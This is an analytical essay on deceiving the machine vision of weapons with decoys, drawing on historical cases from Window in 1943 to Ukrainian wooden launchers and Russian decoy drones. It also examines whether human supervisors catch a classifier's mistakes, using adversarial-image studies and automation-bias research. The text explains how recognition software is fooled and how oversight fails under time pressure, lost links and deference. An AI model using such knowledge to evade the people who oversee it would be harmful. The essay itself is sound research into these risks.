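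A Ukrainian attack on 1 June 2025 seemed to test whether tyres laid on aircraft could mislead drones. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and launched them at bomber bases. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, concludes from video and satellite images that the drones destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Ukraine claimed 41. *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft*, from the satellite imagery newsletter Views From Above, notes that several of the bases had tyre-covered aircraft and simple decoys, which failed to mislead the drones. But CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025) reports that some of the undamaged aircraft seemed to have unusual items on top of them.

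Neither the burnt bombers nor the undamaged ones show whether the tyres worked against machine vision, because people probably did the aiming. Janes thinks that pilots took manual control near the targets, and a person watching live video can recognise a bomber under a few tyres. However, the SBU said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using AI. To learn anything about machine vision from the raid, we would need to know which drones those were, what they flew towards, and whether those targets had tyres on them.

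Even if a Neptune had demonstrably missed a tyre-covered bomber, that would be only limited evidence that the laboratory results carry over. The experiments with turtles and road signs tested learned recognition, and matching a scene against a stored picture is an older technique. Many of the drones in Ukraine differ from the laboratory systems in the same way. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Ukrainian developer's demonstration of last-stage guidance, which locked onto a patch of pixels and kept it in the centre of the picture. Scharre saw no sophisticated machine learning in it. Results on learned recognition don't apply to a weapon like that, but they are relevant to weapons with trained recognition software, which the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia may have had.

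### Why the record is thin

Armed forces have little reason to publish cases in which a weapon was deceived. Doing so could show an enemy how to deceive their own weapons, or prompt it to fix a weapon they had deceived. If RAND is right that a known deception works only once, they can reuse one only by keeping it secret. Manufacturers do talk about their weapons, but they have an interest in selling them. Scharre thought in 2024 that drones might already have carried out attacks entirely on their own without the public knowing, in which case the public could hardly know whether anyone had deceived them.

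Even the people involved often won't know whether a deception worked. If a missile comes down in a field near an air base, its software may have failed to match the target, but jamming, a broken part, wrong coordinates or a defending gunner could have had the same result. Missiles that look for a stored picture generally abandon the attack if they can't find a match, so a successful deception may look like an ordinary miss. The War Zone could describe the Storm Shadow that the Russians recovered only as "either shot down or having malfunctioned", although there was a wreck to photograph.

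The best evidence would be the weapon's own video and a log of the labels and scores its software produced, but the explosion usually destroys both. A drone with a working link can transmit its video before impact, but software is most likely to be steering when jamming has cut that link. So the public sees many recordings of attacks that people steered and few of the software-steered attacks that would settle the question.

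For these reasons, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that deception is rare. As an illustration, if the public heard about one deception in every hundred, there would be about an 82 percent chance of hearing about none in a year with 20. A year with no reports would therefore barely help distinguish 20 cases from none. It would be stronger evidence against thousands of cases, because the public would probably have heard about some of them.

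The lack of reports doesn't show that deception is common either. Someone who believes it is can attribute every missing report to secrecy, but then no lack of reports could count against the belief. The case for concern has to rest on what people have seen machines do.

### How much carries over

Physical objects can mislead machine vision outdoors, including in some commercial products whose software the researchers had not seen. Success against one product does not reliably predict success against another. If Root remembered the Marines' story correctly, at least one military prototype also failed against people who had no technical help.

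Some weapons now in use probably have the same weakness, since their recognition software also learns from labelled pictures. Combining several sensors well and retraining the software quickly probably make deception harder. RAND was probably right about the specialised attacks it studied, at least for hiding things from distant surveillance in 2022, but its study gives no comparable reassurance about false targets.

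It is not known how often anyone has deceived a weapon's machine vision in combat, or how much the tyres at Engels-2 achieved. Outsiders are also unsure how a current military system would perform against a determined opponent, though armed forces may have measured this in their trials.

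## What does the history of decoys and countermeasures teach?

Armed forces rarely admit that someone has deceived a weapon they still use, but they talk more freely about old weapons. People were deceiving sensors long before machine learning, and for some of those deceptions we can compare damage surveys, eyewitness reports or rival sets of figures.

### Foil over Hamburg

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British bombers flying to Hamburg dropped strips of aluminium foil, codenamed Window. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that the strips produced an echo on German radar much like an aircraft's. According to History Learning Site, a German radar station on Heligoland seemed to be tracking 11,000 bombers. The crew assumed that the Allies didn't have that many, and reported that they were "disturbed by so many point-targets looking like aircraft" and that picking up real aircraft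 had become extremely difficult.

The crew noticed the deception at once, but it still worked because they couldn't tell which echoes were real, even though they knew most were false. Britain lost 12 of the 791 aircraft, about 1.5 percent, in a raid that killed more than 1,500 civilians. HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* credits Window for the low loss rate. One night's losses can't show how much the foil contributed, but the station's report is good evidence that it hid the bombers.

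A person supervising a weapon could end up in the same position as that crew. Someone who realises that the machine is detecting false targets can call off the engagement, but may be unable to pick out the real target. Calling it off is often acceptable when the weapon is attacking, but not when it is defending a city.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, the RAF had held Window back for more than a year because it feared that the Luftwaffe would copy it. The Germans had had the same idea and left it unused for the same reason. *The Introduction of Window*, a page on the history of an RAF bomber squadron, recounts that once the secret was out, the British wanted to use Window as widely as possible before the Germans found a way to counter it. Both sides expected the deception to lose its value after its first use, much as RAND's researchers later expected of deceptions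 aimed at AI. The delay also shows how little we can infer when an enemy hasn't used a countermeasure, since each side knew for a long time of a serious weakness in the other's radar and didn't exploit it.

### Flares and better seekers

A heat-seeking missile is a closer precedent for an autonomous weapon than the crew reading a screen on Heligoland, because typically nobody looks through the missile's sensor after launch. A pilot chooses the target, and the missile steers itself towards the heat. The early models of the 1950s could do little more than follow a strong heat source, so a burning flare could draw them away from an aircraft. Engineers responded with seekers that compared heat at different wavelengths, and later with seekers that formed an image of what was ahead. Flares changed in turn, and neither side has gained a permanent advantage.

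As seekers improved, decoys had to resemble aircraft in more ways, and a flare that was merely hot was no longer enough. This is fairly encouraging for weapons builders, since better sensors made deception harder, although they never ended it.

A missile that follows a flare usually ends up in empty sky, but a deceived weapon can also hit something else. In the Falklands War in 1982, two Argentine Exocet missiles hit the British container ship Atlantic Conveyor, and 12 men died. By the usual account, a warship had drawn the missiles away with chaff, the modern name for Window, and they then homed in on the container ship. If that is right, the deceived missiles hit a ship that nobody had chosen as their target, a failure that the experiments with umbrellas and road signs didn't quite show.

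### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo in 1999, mostly from high altitude. A pilot who flew there recalls in an NDU Press article (2019) that more and more decoys appeared as the war went on, meant to draw NATO's attention and bombs. In June 1999 the Pentagon tentatively estimated that the bombing had destroyed 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 artillery pieces.

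Other counts were very different. The Yugoslav general Nebojša Pavković admitted to losing seven tanks, and a reporter who travelled 400 miles through heavily bombed areas for The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* found nothing to contradict that. According to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*, Newsweek published figures of 14 tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces in May 2000, from a US Air Force document that it called suppressed. The investigators behind that document had spent weeks searching Kosovo on foot and by helicopter, and found evidence of 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had called confirmed (Dejevsky, 2000, *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*).

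*Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the Air Force's reply that Newsweek had obtained only a working draft from August 1999. NATO had already published a reduced count of 93 tanks in September 1999. The magazine calls that count conservative because another 60 tanks were probably hit, but the evidence fell short of NATO's standard. The two sides were partly counting different things, since a ground search finds wrecks, while the September count also drew on what pilots had reported and recorded.

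NATO clearly overestimated the damage at first, but nobody has shown how much of the gap between 120 tanks and 14 came from decoys. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* quotes a former alliance commander who said that NATO had "hit a lot of dummy and deception targets", and Yugoslav commanders boasted of hundreds. But NATO's survey found only 25 struck decoys, compared with 974 confirmed hits, according to Business Insider. Everyone who supplied a figure had a reputation to protect, and the survey may have missed some decoys because a bombed dummy leaves less behind than a bombed tank. The gap could also have arisen because pilots reported the same tank twice, bombs missed, or the Yugoslav army towed its wrecks away.

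These investigators could inspect the targets after the war, and they still couldn't settle what the pilots had hit. A force that is still fighting will know less. This is a particular problem for software that learns from experience, because people have to label which of its answers were right. If analysts record a bombed dummy as a destroyed tank and add its picture to the training data, the next version of the software may classify such dummies as tanks with even higher confidence.

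### Wooden launchers in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine was using a small number of American HIMARS rocket launchers to hit valuable Russian targets far behind the front. It also put out wooden decoys that could be impossible to tell from real launchers through a Russian drone's camera, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald. The drones sent the decoys' positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles at them. "When the UAVs see the battery, it's like a VIP target," a senior Ukrainian official told the Post.

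The decoys drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in their first few weeks, and Ukraine then built more. They also spared the 16 real launchers that The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report* counted at the front. Promote Ukraine's *Ukrainian military misleads Russian army* quotes an American diplomat on the Russians: "They've claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent." The decoys may explain some of those claims, though governments at war also exaggerate for other reasons.

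All these accounts go back to the same newspaper report, and the figure of ten missiles came from an anonymous Ukrainian official. Ukraine could gain from the publicity itself, because a Russian crew that has read about wooden launchers may hesitate when it sees a real one.

Russian personnel looked at the camera images before the strike, and there is no sign that they relied on software to recognise the launchers. They badly wanted to find HIMARS and saw what looked like one. Their approval of the strike was an ordinary form of human control, but it didn't prevent the mistake.

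### Drones made to be shot at

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its long-range attacks, mainly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. On radar both look enough like armed Shahed drones that defenders treat them as threats. According to Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. At $500,000 a missile, shooting down 100 decoys would cost Ukraine $50 million, while the decoys would cost Russia less than $1 million.

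Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors, including a drone called the Sting that costs about $2,500. If one Sting brings down one $10,000 decoy, Russia spends four times as much on the exchange as Ukraine. But the decoy still occupies a crew that might have been chasing an armed drone.

Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks, but the report Maurin links to, from the news agency Ukrinform, gives a Ukrainian air force spokesman's figure of about 40 percent. More recent counts don't list decoys separately, but they can be used to set an upper limit. *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site h.ua, reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 drones that week and that almost 60 percent were jet-powered Shaheds. If all the jets were armed, decoys made up at most a little over 40 percent of the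 week's drones, and the true share was lower because the rest included ordinary armed Shaheds. For the night attacks of November as a whole, Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counts 6,421 drones, about 44 percent of them jet-powered. On the same assumption, decoys could still have made up half of the month's total.

Decoys also distort the defenders' statistics. Ukraine reported that it had stopped 83 percent of all drones in that November week. The rate was 77.4 percent for the jets and 91 percent for everything else, which includes the decoys. Every unarmed drone that Ukraine shoots down raises the overall rate without removing a warhead. Measuring how well the defence protects people requires counting only the armed drones, which is possible only if someone knows which ones were armed.

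That is becoming harder. According to Ukraine's military intelligence, a new version of the Gerbera decoy, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead up to 1,200 kilometres (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). A defender who correctly recognises a Gerbera and lets it pass as a decoy could now let a warhead through.

### What the deceiver wants

American deception manuals teach planners to decide first what they want an enemy commander to do, then what the commander would have to believe to do it, and finally what the commander should be allowed to see. On this view, a decoy fails if the enemy notices it but doesn't act on it, however realistic it is, and even a crude decoy can succeed if the enemy fires at it.

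Another lesson in the manuals is that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already holds than to create a new one. This is known as Magruder's principle, after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In 1862 he marched a small force around to make it look large, and the opposing general, who already thought he was outnumbered, held back. The Russians who fired at wooden launchers were also expecting launchers.

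A single decoy may not be enough to deceive an enemy. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* argues for reviving the "ghost armies" of the Second World War. It holds that deception works best when physical objects, electronic signals and troop behaviour all agree, and when it serves the wider plan. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) gives an example from December 2024. Near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. The Ukrainians then attacked elsewhere with uncrewed ground vehicles.

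Maurin learned the same thing in a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. The Ukrainians didn't know whether they still held a trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's heat-sensing camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the position, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. The Ukrainians could tell from this reaction who held the trench.

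### From the commander to the classifier

Maurin argues that deception doctrine should now address not just the enemy commander but also the automated chain that senses objects, classifies them and feeds decisions, including how fast that chain works. Maurin would judge a deception by whether the enemy spends more engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether the deception gives the deceiver's own forces more freedom to act.

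The argument goes further than its evidence, as Maurin acknowledges. The radio call deceived people. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. The article discloses that Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. Maurin would presumably benefit if armies accepted the argument, which is a reason to ask for measurements but doesn't make the argument wrong.

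On this account, even a decoy that fails may be useful, because analysts or software must spend time on it before they reject it. This is easy to believe of analysts after Heligoland, where the crew doubted the echoes and still lost the bombers among them. It is less clear for software, because a classifier doesn't get tired and may be able to reject a thousand false targets as reliably as the first. The shortage would then come later in the process, in the people who check its answers or the missiles available to act on them.

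The US Army has been moving in a similar direction, with deception emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in its new concept of operations, according to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026). The same month, the Army's vice chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, issued *How the Army Fights* (2026), a guide to larger operations. It describes a battlefield on which constant observation makes hiding and surprise increasingly difficult, and it calls for large numbers of robots and AI in Army units. An article in Small Wars Journal that Maurin builds on argues that forces under such observation must use deception when concealment fails.

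In 2025, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division presented a decoy emitter that makes troops seem to be somewhere they are not, according to AFCEA's *Army Authorities Expect New Tools To Help Advance TiC 2.0*. The Army expects opponents to try the same thing, and a plan for its intelligence sensors, hosted by DVIDS, lists "overcoming adversary deception" among its initiatives. Neither example shows that a decoy has misled an enemy's classifier in battle.

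### What is new about deceiving a classifier

Magruder's principle depends on an enemy with beliefs. The crew on Heligoland dismissed the apparent 11,000 bombers because they knew roughly how many the Allies had. Unless its makers add a check on whether the whole scene is plausible, recognition software will label each object separately, without regard to the size of the enemy's air force. It could then report 11,000 bombers with high confidence in each one.

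The history of flares also suggests that better sensors force deceivers to make better likenesses, but learned recognition may not follow that pattern. The classifier that labelled a printed turtle a rifle could take in far more detail than an early heat-seeker, yet the turtle looked nothing like a rifle. It only had to match the features the software had learned to associate with rifles. If a person also sees the picture, the object again has to look convincing, unless it escapes their attention.

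The other difference is how many weapons can fail at once. Suppose an army sends out 100 weapons, each with a 5 percent chance of mistaking a decoy for a real target. If their errors are independent, an average of five weapons will make this mistake. Ten or more would make it in only about 3 percent of such attacks, and 20 or more in about one in ten million. A commander could reasonably plan for about five failures.

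Now suppose that all 100 weapons run the same model, share one weakness and meet the same kind of decoy. There is a 5 percent chance that the decoy triggers the weakness and all 100 fail, and a 95 percent chance that none fail. The average number of failures is still 0.05 × 100 = 5, but there are never exactly five. The failure of all 100, which was practically impossible before, now has a probability of one in twenty.

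Most real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* weapons each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically falls from the average. With 100 weapons and a 5 percent failure rate, it is about 2.2 when the errors are independent and 21.8 when they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 7.2, more than three times the independent figure. Trial results that include only an average error rate don't show the correlation or the spread.

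Shared errors also make agreement between weapons less informative. If two drones each mistake a decoy for a rocket launcher 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that both mistake the same decoy is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If they share the weakness and are fooled by the same decoys, the chance is still 5 percent, and the second drone's report adds no information. A supervisor who sees ten such drones agree may take that as strong confirmation, even though it is no better evidence than a report from one.

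An army could divide the 100 weapons equally among four different models. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, the chance of losing all 100 would fall to one in 160,000, although the chance of losing at least one group of 25 would rise to about 19 percent. But different products can share a weakness, as in the FlyTrap experiments, where a single umbrella drew in drones from two manufacturers. The 5 percent figure also applies only until the enemy learns which deceptions work.

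### Decoys fool people too

However, every successful decoy in Kosovo and every wooden launcher that drew a missile fooled somebody, and people can also make the same mistakes as each other. Pilots in one squadron read the same intelligence and have the same training. The Russian crews hunting for HIMARS probably shared the same orders and much the same idea of what a launcher looked like from above. Replacing software with people would make errors less correlated, perhaps much less, but not independent.

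People do differ in ways that copies of a program don't. One pilot may notice that a tank hasn't moved for a week and can warn the others. Two copies of a classifier given the same picture will usually give the same answer, and neither will detect anything it wasn't trained or built to detect. Small differences in angle and light can lead the copies to different answers, though in the car tests such differences didn't change the result from run to run.

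Developers can also add a known decoy to the training data. Maurin accepts that although a deceptive signature may work on first exposure, a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. A shared model has an advantage because one update can correct all 100 weapons, whereas an army has to retrain its crews a few at a time. The RAF hurried to use Window in 1943 because it feared this kind of learning.

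Retraining has limits, though. If a wooden launcher and a real one look identical through a given camera, more labelled examples won't help the software tell them apart. It needs another kind of sensor or some knowledge of how launchers behave. Training it to reject decoys can also make it reject real targets, and with drones like the Gerbera-2, even a correct rejection of the old type could be dangerous. Someone also has to discover that the weapon was wrong before the software can be updated. NATO's investigators had weeks on the ground in Kosovo to check for such errors, and the matter was still in dispute when they finished.

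## Would a human supervisor notice that the machine had been deceived?

Much of the case for human control assumes that a person supervising a weapon can spot a deception. They have to do so before the strike, usually on a screen, whereas NATO's investigators in Kosovo could inspect wrecks in person.

The argument that a human supervisor would notice starts from the odd mistakes that machines make. In a well-known experiment, software labelled a picture of a school bus an ostrich after researchers made changes that people could hardly see. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) write in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that a human operator would never make that mistake, so a person who takes a real part in the decision can serve as a "fail-safe".

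If people and machines make different mistakes, even an imperfect supervisor helps a lot. Suppose a decoy fools the software one time in ten, and the supervisor misses one in ten of those mistakes. Then one decoy in a hundred would draw an attack. The rate would be higher if the supervisor's judgement were not independent of the software's, either because the same decoy fools both or because the software's answer sways the supervisor.

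### What altered pictures do to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether pictures altered to fool software also fool people. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, covered each one with random patterns, and asked whether it had shown, for example, a cat or a dog. Some pictures had been visibly altered to make software choose the wrong animal. People made more mistakes on those pictures than on unaltered ones. They also made more mistakes on them than on pictures with the same alteration turned upside down, which left the picture just as messy but hardly affected the software. When a picture showed neither animal, people leaned towards the answer that the alteration favoured.

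With no time limit, the alterations generally didn't fool people. The researchers used such brief glimpses to bring out small effects, and a supervisor would normally have much longer to look. The alterations can evidently affect human vision, but the experiment gives little reason to expect them to fool an operator who looks properly.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team with many of the same members, removed the time limit. They ran three experiments with nearly 400 people in each, showing them two almost identical versions of one picture and asking, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. In one experiment, 52 percent of people's choices matched what the software would have chosen when the alteration was faintest, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. For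 a neural network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures, the figure was 85.3 percent. People made few errors when they only had to name what a picture showed.

Extra time didn't remove every error, though. In a separate test with stronger alterations, people with unlimited time to look at pictures of cats and dogs got 13.5 percent of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 percent of the control pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger alterations may have caused errors just by hiding parts of the animals.

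In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the machine's mistake. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments, told most of them to "think like a machine", and had them pick the label that software had given to a strange picture. In the first experiment, people chose between two labels and picked the machine's 74 percent of the time. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people might help defend machines against such pictures.

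Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much weaker agreement between people and the machine than there had seemed to be. People choosing from 48 labels picked the machine's label about 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. The researchers then ran a test with four labels that all suited the picture fairly well, such as "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve. Agreement was 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. People had apparently beaten chance in the earlier test by ruling out labels that clearly didn't fit the picture.

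This dispute is about how alike human and machine vision are. Low agreement between them helps a supervisor, whose job is to disagree when the machine is wrong. But most of the people in Zhou and Firestone's experiments knew that the machine had given surprising answers, which a supervisor would have to discover. The experiments also show that people readily see a resemblance once someone has suggested a label. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, a distinction a classifier can't make. A supervisor may find that distinction harder to make when the object is a grey smudge beside a road and the screen has already labelled it "launcher".

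None of these experiments used blurred overhead images of vehicles or showed the machine's label on the screen as a recommendation. They support a fairly narrow version of the hopeful argument, that a person with a clear picture and enough time will usually recognise an object that looks nothing like its label. The FlyTrap survey also suggested that an object can mislead software without alarming most people, since few found the umbrella suspicious.

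### Decoys made for people

Russians who checked drone pictures of wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine mistook them for real ones. A supervisor shown a decoy like that sees nothing wrong, because the label matches the picture. Even an attentive supervisor will approve the strike for the same reason that the software proposed it.

A human supervisor makes deception harder, because an object has to mislead a person as well as a classifier. Supervision should prevent attacks on objects like the turtle that software mistook for a rifle. It helps much less against inflatable tanks and plywood guns, which armies built to fool people long before targeting software existed.

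Looking at the screen also does little to help a supervisor notice the deception if it shows no image of the target. Air-defence crews typically see symbols that a computer has drawn from radar signals. They can't recognise an airliner by looking at its symbol, so if the computer has drawn the wrong one, they need another source of information to discover the mistake.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

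Crews supervised the American Patriot air-defence system during the invasion of Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the system's radar and computer detect, identify and track objects in the air, and that Raytheon, the manufacturer, describes it as automated with a human override. In March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Breaking Defense reports that two of the 11 Patriot launches in the war brought down allied aircraft.

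The Patriot system's computer mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile, though nobody was trying to deceive it, and the crew believed that they were the target. The British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The Army's usual practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made matters worse.

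In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, concluded from this that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". A human formally had the power to stop both shots. Patriot would sit well above the bottom level on the scale of human control that Amoroso and Tamburrini use, but in those engagements the human role added little protection.

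The crews' readiness to trust the computer is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, the air-defence system on its warships. It concludes that training, doctrine and procedures can build this bias into an organisation or reduce it, though accidents remain possible either way.

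An accident involving Aegis suggests the opposite problem, that people can wrongly distrust the machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling supervisors to distrust the machine would therefore be a poor rule. They need to know when to distrust it, and the people at the controls did not know this in either accident.

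### Experiments with advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how far people defer to a machine's advice. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries look at pictures of aircraft and decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. People had 10 seconds in the easier rounds and 7 in the harder ones. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

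People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice in about 20 percent of rounds. The figure rose to 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

However, the experiment measured how often people changed their minds, which included correcting a wrong answer on good advice. Most people also couldn't do the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, when guessing would have given about 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem.

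Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In practice, the cadets got 77 percent of answers right and the civilians 52 percent. The researchers estimate that when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

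These percentages include rounds in which people had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no right answer to abandon. If first answers were right about as often as in practice, a rough estimate is that wrong advice from the AI led cadets to abandon about 11 percent of their correct aircraft identifications, and civilians about 35 percent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject some 90 percent of all correct advice. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or some 519. That is close to the 516 trials the researchers counted, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the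 same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, which it would be in ordinary use, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other. An operator facing a new kind of decoy is in a similar position, because the system has passed its trials but is wrong about the object on the screen.

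The results are encouraging about training, but limited. The cadets were students, not operators, and had volunteered for an exercise that earned them a little course credit. The experiment couldn't test whether people notice something that the machine has failed to report. Its AI was also wrong half the time, and an army would be unlikely to buy such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. A weapon that is right 98 times in 100 may be harder to supervise than one that is right half the time, because its operator gets so little practice in catching its mistakes.

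### What a supervisor needs

To catch a deception, a supervisor needs information that doesn't come from the deceived machine, time to use it, some reason to doubt, and a working link to the weapon.

The Ukrainian crew consulted a digital map before the attack in Borysivka. The map was independent of the camera, so an object placed in front of the lens could not have changed it. Looking at the same video again would have been a weaker check. Without independent information, a supervisor may be in the same position as the radar crew on Heligoland, who knew that most of their echoes were false but couldn't tell which ones were bombers.

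Military software is mostly meant to save time, which commanders can use to check targets or to attack more of them. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to find and identify targets, used 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If the 20 handle as many targets as the 2,000 did, each person is responsible for a hundred times as many. The software does much of the work, but people still have to judge whether to trust it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, draws on earlier research to warn that time pressure can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

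Sources disagree about how little time reviewers get in practice. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers spent only seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, longer reviews would not have helped much, because the reviewers were applying a rule that allowed the errors.

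The best-known case of a person doubting the machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He therefore had a reason to doubt the warning, an independent source to check it against, and at least a few minutes to decide. A competent deceiver tries to deny the supervisor all three, especially the reason to doubt, by showing people what they already expect to see.

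None of this helps if the supervisor has lost contact with the weapon. Armies often add autonomy so that a weapon can keep working when jamming cuts the link, which means the supervisor is likely to be out of contact in the attacks the autonomy was meant for. Those attacks may well face the most decoys too, since a force that protects a site with jammers also has good reason to put decoys there.

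If the link fails more often at sites with decoys, using its average reliability can overstate how many deceived attacks a supervisor would stop. Suppose a supervisor with a link catches 60 percent of deceptions, and the link works in 80 percent of all attacks but only 30 percent of attacks on sites with decoys. Supervision then stops 18 percent of the deceived attacks (0.3 × 0.6), rather than the 48 percent calculated from the average (0.8 × 0.6).

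### A thousand proposals

Even with a perfect link, a reviewer has to find a few deceptions among many sound proposals. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them because it was deceived. A fairly good reviewer might catch 60 percent of the deceptions and wrongly reject only 5 percent of the sound proposals. That reviewer would stop 12 mistaken attacks, miss 8, and reject 49 of the 980 sound proposals.

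The reviewer has rejected 61 proposals and was right about 12 of them, roughly one in five. More generally, if a share *p* of proposals is deceived, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of rejections that are right is

*pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The result depends heavily on *p*. If 200 of the 1,000 proposals resulted from deception, the same reviewer would rightly reject 120 and wrongly reject 40, so three in four rejections would be correct. At these error rates, even a capable reviewer will usually be wrong when they overrule the machine, unless more than about 7.7 percent of the proposals result from deception.

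A commander who only counted mistakes would conclude that the reviewer was making things worse. The reviewer made 57 mistakes, missing 8 deceptions and rejecting 49 sound targets, while someone who approved everything would have made 20. Reviewers who are told often enough that they rejected a sound target will learn to defer to the machine, and by this count they will make fewer mistakes as they do.

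But a missed deception may kill people nobody meant to attack, while a wrongly rejected target can often wait for a second look. The review cuts the share of approved attacks that result from deception from 2 percent to about 0.85 percent, which could easily justify 49 delays when civilians are nearby. When a crew is defending a city against missiles, however, each wrong rejection may let a warhead through, so the same review could cause more deaths than it prevents.

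Real reviewers would also learn less from experience than this example suggests. If they reject a target, nobody attacks it, and they may never find out what it was. If they approve a decoy, the explosion may be recorded as a success, as some of the hits in Kosovo probably were. Most of the complaints they hear will come from people who wanted the attack to go ahead.

Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a similar problem with a radiation-therapy machine in the 1980s. The machine often stopped with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press a key to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing the key, sometimes dozens of times a day. When the machine did malfunction, one operator restarted it several times and gave a patient repeated overdoses. A target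 reviewer would be dismissing their own doubts rather than a machine's warnings, but the habit forms in the same way, because people stop paying attention to an alarm that is nearly always false.

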